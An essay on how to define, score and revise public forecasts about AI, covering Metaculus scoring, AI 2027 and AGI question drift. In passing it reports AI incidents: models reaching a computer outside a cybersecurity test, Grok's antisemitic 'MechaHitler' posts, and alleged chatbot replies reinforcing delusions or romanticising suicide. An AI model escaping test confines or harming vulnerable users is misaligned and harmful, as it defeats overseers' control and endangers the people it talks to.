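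Toews's verdict still depended on when he gave it and what he required. He wrote before the year had ended, so he could not consider later evidence, such as Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection of posts from X, which came out in 2026 and includes incidents from late 2025. Few of those incidents would have satisfied Toews, who wanted an AI "formulating and acting on its own goals". But a screenshot can't establish an AI's goals, so a judge applying this standard can reject almost any case.

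The trader who had complained wrote a stricter Manifold question, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, which excluded errors by operators and drivers. Another user objected that no event would ever meet its requirement of a direct and unambiguous cause.

A later Manifold question about loss of control sets a threshold of $100 million in damage and lists incident databases among its sources. It requires public documentation by December 31, 2026. An event in the last week of December would have to be documented within days, but the median delay in Allmendinger and colleagues' sample was 117 days.

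A version of Toews's question for 2027 could avoid most of these problems:

| | Toews's version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The "first real AI safety incident" | An AI system enters, or copies itself to, a computer that nobody had authorised it to use, without a person telling it to use that computer |
| Tests | Unclear | An event during a test counts only if the system reaches a computer outside the test |
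| Source | Anything publicly reported | An AI Incident Database entry that cites logs or a written statement from the developer, the operator or a government agency |
| Cut-off date | Toews's year-end review | The event must happen by December 31, 2027, and the judges read the database on June 30, 2028 |
| Judge | Toews | Three people named in advance, with no money at stake, who decide by majority and publish their reasons |

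The definition is based on an action that can be recorded in logs rather than on the AI's goals. It excludes deception and manipulation, which would need separate questions. If the median delay holds, the six-month wait should catch most, but not all, events from late December. A longer wait would catch more but postpone the answer.

Known cases are a good way to check the wording. Claude's hacking in 2025 would not count, because people chose the targets. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would count, but only because of the rule about tests. According to the database's title for the incident, OpenAI's models did this "During Cybersecurity Evaluation", so without the rule the judges could reasonably disagree about whether it counts.

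In December 2024 Toews knew of no real example, so forecasters had no past cases to estimate a frequency from. Given that case from 2026, they should start from a fairly high probability of another in 2027. Asking whether there will be at least five would then show more clearly where they disagree than asking whether there will be at least one.

### Did Grok refute AI 2027?

*AI 2027* also predicted, in its passage on late 2025, that in real use "there are no longer any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024". Its examples of those incidents are Gemini telling a user to die and the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. A footnote says that these were interesting because users didn't seem to have encouraged them, and that people who tried would still be able to make AIs say "all sorts of things".

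In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this as extreme as the earlier cases and call it a potential counterexample. They didn't decide whether it was one, because the posts came partly from users' prompting and partly from Grok's own behaviour.

A defender of the prediction can argue that users provoked Grok, or that July is too early for a statement about late 2025. Provocation is a matter of degree, and one could test its role by sending the same messages to other chatbots and to versions of Grok from before and after the episode. If only the July version replied with praise for Hitler, the users' messages alone would not explain the replies.

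The defence based on dates raises other difficult cases. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 includes a report that Gemini reinforced a Florida user's delusions before his suicide in early October 2025. It also includes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT romanticised suicide to a Colorado man who died that November. Both are allegations, and the users' own messages may have influenced the replies. If the allegations are true, the harm was far worse than an insult from a chatbot. Editors added both entries in 2026, so they may not have been in the database when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the prediction that February.

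The prediction looks more wrong than right, but a firm grade is impossible because *AI 2027* didn't define "extreme", which could refer to how bizarre or how harmful a reply is.

### Records that would settle the next forecast

Each of these disputes depended on a fact that incident records often lack. To grade the prediction in *AI 2027*, a judge needs the messages before the offensive reply, the company's hidden instructions to the chatbot and the version of the model. To grade Toews's prediction, a judge needs to know what people had told the AI to do. Databases could add fields for these facts and mark them "unknown" when nobody has disclosed them. Readers could then at least see how many cases a judge could decide.

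Forecasts of yearly counts need both the date of each incident and the date its entry was added. The AI Incident Database has saved weekly snapshots since March 2021, so a judge can reconstruct what it contained on a given day. Researchers could also use the snapshots to measure how quickly late cases arrive and correct the latest year's total for them.

The incident record needed to resolve a long-range question may also disappear before the question resolves. Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025) asks whether an official list of AI safety incidents will exist on January 1, 2030, and 42 forecasters put the chance at 50%. Questions for 2030 should therefore name a second source in case the first has closed.

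## How to revise a deadline so that the prediction can still be tested

A forecaster who names a date in 2030 has years to learn something new, and should change the date if the evidence warrants it. The new date should be added as a separate forecast, with the old one left to be scored. If the forecaster replaces the old forecast instead, nobody can count it as wrong, and the forecaster escapes the test.

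Suppose in January 2026 a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of being reached by the end of 2027. In January 2027 the forecaster lowers this to 30%, and the milestone isn't reached in time. If both forecasts stay on record, with Brier scores of 0.36 and 0.09, a reader can see that the forecaster was too confident at first and then improved. If the forecaster quotes only the 30%, the reader can't see the earlier mistake.

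Dropping the old number is the crudest way to avoid having a prediction tested. A forecaster can also keep the date but narrow the claim, as Amodei did when he defended his forecast about "the code" by pointing to some of Anthropic's teams. Or the forecaster can wait until the deadline has passed and then say the forecast depended on a condition that had not been stated before.

### A date that keeps receding

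A median that is always five years away, like one that is always 20 years away, can reflect a constant yearly probability. For five years, that probability is

$$1 - 0.5^{1/5} \approx 13\%$$

On that view, the chance of five years without the event is 50%, and the chance of ten is 25%. A rival who gives the event a 2% chance each year would put the chance of ten years without it at $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. If ten years pass without the event, the evidence favours the rival's view by about 3.3 to 1, and someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should put 77% on the rival's. After 20 years without the event, the ratio would be almost 11 to 1.

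The first forecaster never contradicted themselves, but their forecast still became less credible. If they had no other evidence, they should have learned something from the ten years. An onlooker who gives the two views equal weight starts with a median of about 11 years. After ten years without the event, the onlooker trusts the 2% view more, and the median is about 22 years away. The onlooker's predicted date is now 21 years later than it was at the start. This is a better response to the evidence than a constant five-year wait, though it would look worse in a headline.

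The calculation uses only the fact that the event hasn't happened. There is plenty of other evidence about AI, and visible progress could justify keeping the wait at five years or shortening it. A forecaster who relies on such progress has to say what it was, so that others can judge whether it was enough.

### Revisions in a known direction

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If they expect to raise it on average, they should raise it now. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and knows that an informative test of AI will take place next year. They think the test has a 30% chance of going well, in which case they would raise their forecast to 75%. Otherwise they would lower it to 25%. The average is $0.3 \times 75\% + 0.7 \times 25\% = 40\%$, so the forecast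 is consistent. They are more likely to lower the forecast than to raise it, but they would lower it by only 15 percentage points, compared with a rise of 35.

A run of revisions in one direction does not by itself show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. The chance that something will happen by a fixed deadline normally falls with each uneventful year. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of many such events, about four in five will never happen, and the forecaster may lower those forecasts step by step to zero. The rest will jump to 100%. Median dates can move later for the same reason. Runs can also occur by chance. If revisions were equally likely to go either way, one forecaster in 16 would make five in a row in the same direction.

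A better test is to average all of a forecaster's revisions over many questions, counting increases as positive and decreases as negative. If the average is far from zero, the forecaster has probably been slow to react to news. Five revisions to a single date are too few for this test.

Forecasts of AGI have recently moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that in the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two rounds a year apart, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement across independent methods makes the evidence stronger.

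The shift suggests that the older forecasts underestimated the progress that was coming. But the methods are not very independent, because the people who answer surveys, trade on markets and build models have all seen the same AI systems, and often one another's forecasts. The shift also doesn't mean that next year's dates will be earlier again, and anyone who believes they will be should already be using the earlier date. A run of revisions in one direction can end quickly. Kokotajlo's dates for AGI moved later throughout 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

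Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". That is fine as a description of past revisions, but if Hassabis also expects to name a nearer date next year, he should name it now. AI Forecast Ledger still lists an earlier forecast of his, five to ten years, as pending. If AGI arrives in three years, the record will show that this earlier forecast was too late.

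### Scoring a forecast that changes

Metaculus lets forecasters change their answers as often as they like, and scores every answer in proportion to how long it stood. For yes-or-no questions, one of its scores is equivalent to

$$100 \times (1 + \log_2 p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Saying 50% earns 0, and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. Like the Brier score, it gives forecasters no reason to bluff.

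Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works through a question that stays open for five days and resolves "yes":

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | None | 40% | 70% | No change | 80% | |
| Score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

If only the last forecast counted, this person would score 68, and the bad start would have no effect. Because the score is an average, the forecaster's improvement helps it, but having been wrong on the second day still hurts it.

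The average score has to cover the whole period the question was due to stay open, even if the question resolves early. Otherwise forecasters could exploit questions such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only in 2030. A forecaster could say nearly 100% in the first years, when only a "yes" could end the question, and lower the number later. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the time after an early resolution as zero. If a question was due to run for a year and resolves "yes" after three months, someone who said 90% throughout gets 21 points instead of 85.

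Averaging scores over time may give a poor score to people with good judgement who are too busy to update, as Metaculus admits in an essay on its scoring system. A "spot score" avoids this by counting only the forecast that stood at one set time. For a famous deadline, the spot score at the date of publication reveals more than the average, since no later revision can improve it. The average shows whether the forecaster responded well to news. Publishing both would stop forecasters from using a good revision to hide a bad original, and critics from judging them only by their oldest forecast.

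### How a definition from 2020 aged

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question that opened on Metaculus in January 2020, forecasters estimate when a single AI system will be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person, of the kind required for a prize called the Loebner Silver Prize
- do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
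- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play

This definition was careful for its time, since the tasks were varied, difficult and possible to check. But the Loebner contest no longer runs. A judge can also expose a chatbot by asking for something its developer trained it to refuse, so a system may fail the Turing test for reasons that have little to do with its intelligence. Companies now train models on so much text that outsiders can't confirm how many SAT exams it contains. AI companies also have little to gain from publishing a result on a video game from the 1980s.

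Opinions have also changed about which task would delay the question's resolution. In May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* called the Turing test the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail. By February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick considered the Turing test passed and only the Atari game left. But Mollick credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronouns and GPT-4 with the SAT, while the question requires one system to do all four tasks. A newer model could probably match all three results, but someone would have to test it.

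The rules, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, allow the question to resolve through a demonstration or a credible statement by the system's developers. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of the author's choice decide by majority vote. The answer would be the date the system's abilities first became public, so a vote in 2027 could produce a date in 2026.

The question was still open in June 2026, with about 1,700 forecasters, and AI Forecast Ledger listed weakly general AI as pending on September 4. Copies of the page from different months show how the median has moved:

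| Copy of the question page | Median date | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, June 2025 | February 7, 2027 | 20 months |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | 22 months |
| Metaculus, September 2025 | April 16, 2027 | 19 months |
| Anthony, late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | 24 months |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | 24 months |

The date moved more than 16 months later in about a year, so the expected wait stayed close to two years. A median that is always two years away implies a yearly probability of 29%, so a year without the event would be unsurprising.

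This drift may have come from a growing doubt among forecasters that anyone would run the missing tests. It shouldn't be read as a loss of confidence in AI, which advanced faster over that year than most of them had expected. Skill at games no longer looks like much of an obstacle. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. But that result can't resolve the question, which requires *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median is now partly a forecast of what testers and judges will do.

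The question is also nearly useless for scoring forecasters. It is due to close in 2200. If it resolves in June 2028 and Metaculus applies its usual rule, forecasters will score zero for the remaining 171 years, and even a perfect forecast since 2020 would earn only about 9 of a possible 183 points. The page sets the spot score time as January 20, 2020, two days after the question opened, so that score excludes everyone who joined later. A series of yearly questions on whether the system will exist by the end of that year would have produced several scores by now.

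### What to settle before the first forecast

Forecasters should freeze the definition on the day of publication, because rewording it later can turn a miss into a hit. The State of AI Report never edits its predictions after publication, and it treats the date as part of the prediction. In 2018 its editors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019. They kept that verdict because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast," even though chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

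A definition that stays fixed when the deadline changes should include the test conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A forecast that AI would reach 90% could therefore be right or wrong depending on which software was used, a detail few forecasters would think to mention.

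A frozen definition will become outdated, as the Metaculus question's has. Forecasters tend to resent the results when a judge applies outdated wording literally, and Alexander complains that markets and Metaculus are always "gaming resolution criteria". The remedy is to keep the old question open with its original wording and add a new one under a different name. If forecasters answer both for a while, readers can see how much of a change in the predicted date comes from the new definition.

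A prediction can still be tested after its deadline is revised only if it has a definition that stays the same. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the last of the State of AI Report's nine new predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. The report's editors have promised to grade predictions with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest, but this one states none. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society notes that neither named a test. A generous grader could therefore have called the prediction fulfilled before the editors published it. A grader who used the definition from the LEAP panel, whose median expert expects AGI around the middle of the century, might call it a miss at the end of 2027.

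The judge should be someone other than the forecaster, because forecasters are tempted to mark a near miss as a success. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and gave its ten from 2025 two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is 20% if only full hits count, and 45% if partial hits count as half. The report gives a reason for each verdict and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, which is about as much as a self-grader can do. AI Forecast Ledger, an outside grader, has two AI models from different companies check verdicts blind. This protects against favouritism, but not against a badly chosen test, such as counting radiologists to grade a claim about reading scans.

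Forecasters should also say in advance what happens to a forecast if its condition fails. Conditional forecasts, such as the AI Futures Project's dates, can be useful. Sarma and colleagues argue that telling an official something has a 20% chance does little to show whether any policy would change that chance, and they recommend forecasts that compare policies. But if the condition is vague, a forecaster can void any miss by claiming that the condition wasn't met.

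A forecast that depends on a condition remains mostly testable if the forecaster also publishes the probability of the condition and a forecast for the case where it fails. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 if there is no long pause in AI development and 10% if there is one, and gives such a pause a 20% chance. The overall forecast is $0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 50\%$. If a pause happens, the 60% is void, but a judge can still score the 10%, the 20% and the 50%. The definition of a pause needs a threshold, such as a legal halt to large training runs that lasts at least six months. Otherwise the forecaster could use a delay of a few weeks at one company to excuse a missed deadline.

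### What to publish with each revision

Every version of the prediction should go into a dated archive that the forecaster can't alter. This protects the forecaster as well as the reader, because the archive can disprove a false report that the forecaster once said something bolder. AI Forecast Ledger keeps such a history of its own verdicts. Its entry on Hinton's prediction about radiologists shows that it withdrew the verdict for regrading on June 25, 2026, marked the prediction wrong on July 2, and checked it against newer data in August. The entry also links to archived copies of its sources.

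Each version of the forecast should give a probability for every year, not just a median. Here is an invented forecast with one revision. Each figure is the chance that the milestone arrives in that year if it has not arrived earlier.

| Year | Forecast of January 2026 | Forecast of January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | Did not arrive |
| 2027 | 20% | 15% |
| 2028 | 25% | 20% |
| 2029 | 25% | 20% |
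| 2030 | 25% | 20% |

The median moves from 2029 in the first version to 2030 in the second because the forecaster changed their mind, and they should explain why. Readers can use the yearly figures to check that the move didn't come from 2026 passing without the milestone. Removing 2026 from the first version leaves a 40% chance by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029, so its median is still in 2029.

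Yearly figures can also be scored every year. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the Brier scores for that year are 0.04 for the older forecast and 0.0225 for the newer one. The difference is small, but it adds to the record before 2030.

### Tests along the way

A forecast for 2035 needs intermediate predictions, or nobody will learn much about its accuracy for nine years. Anthropic hadn't supplied any for its forecast of powerful AI, so Greenblatt had to construct them. The useful ones are those on which the forecaster and a rival disagree. If one gives an event a 90% chance and the other gives it 85%, they will learn almost nothing about who is right from whether it happens, however impressive the event is.

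The forecaster should also state which observations would trigger a revision of the main forecast, and how large the revision would be. They then can't dismiss those observations as irrelevant later. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for governments whose plans assume AGI is far off: AI systems complete, on their own, software projects lasting several weeks, or they substantially automate more than half of AI research. The software trigger is fairly easy to check once somebody has chosen the projects. The research trigger would need its own resolution criteria, because there is no agreed way to measure half of AI research.

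Both of these triggers would move the date earlier. The list should also include observations that would move it later, such as a year in which the length of tasks that AI can complete fails to double. Otherwise, the forecaster can revise in only one direction. The forecaster in the earlier example allowed for both directions. They named the test, gave it a 30% chance of going well, and said their forecast would go to 75% if it did and 25% if it didn't. Readers can check before the test that these numbers are consistent, and afterwards that the forecaster revised as promised.

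### Ridicule

A forecaster who accepts all these rules might still decide it is safer to say "soon". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists predictions as either falsified or open, so it leaves out predictions that come true and predictions without a date. Newspapers mocked Kokotajlo for "delaying" doomsday, but people who had never published a date could not be mocked in this way.

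The Archive also treats cautious forecasts as certain. It lists as falsified I. J. Good's 1965 statement that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" before the end of the century. If Good meant 55%, he gave a 45% chance to what happened, so the outcome is hardly any evidence against him. The Archive also includes a 1970 prediction of human-level AI within eight years that was attributed to Minsky, though he denied making it.

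Ridiculing forecasters for honest revisions silences some of them and makes others slower to revise. A forecaster who fears a headline about changing their mind will put off the change and then make it in steps too small to attract notice. The forecaster could have predicted the direction of these revisions, and reacting so slowly makes the forecasts worse.

The objection is right about the incentives, but they depend partly on how people keep score. In public debate, people lose nothing by staying silent, but a wrong prediction damages their reputation. On Metaculus, a forecaster who hasn't answered a question scores zero, and anyone who can predict better than chance can expect to score higher by answering early. Graders of public predictions could copy this by recording hits as well as misses, basing scores on the stated probabilities, and noting which prominent participants declined to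 give one.

Forecasters who give narrow ranges and miss should lose some credibility. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. They could make their ranges as wide as they liked, but on a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them (Carlini, 2025). Carlini still urges people to publish as many falsifiable predictions as they can, so that they can later hold themselves to what they predicted.

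Forecasters who would be harmed by publicity could lodge their forecasts with a third party, who would publish them after the deadline. This would keep the forecasts out of the news until then and still leave a record to score. The third party would have to publish every forecast on a date fixed in advance, because a forecaster who could choose which to reveal might lodge ten forecasts with different dates and reveal only the one that came true.
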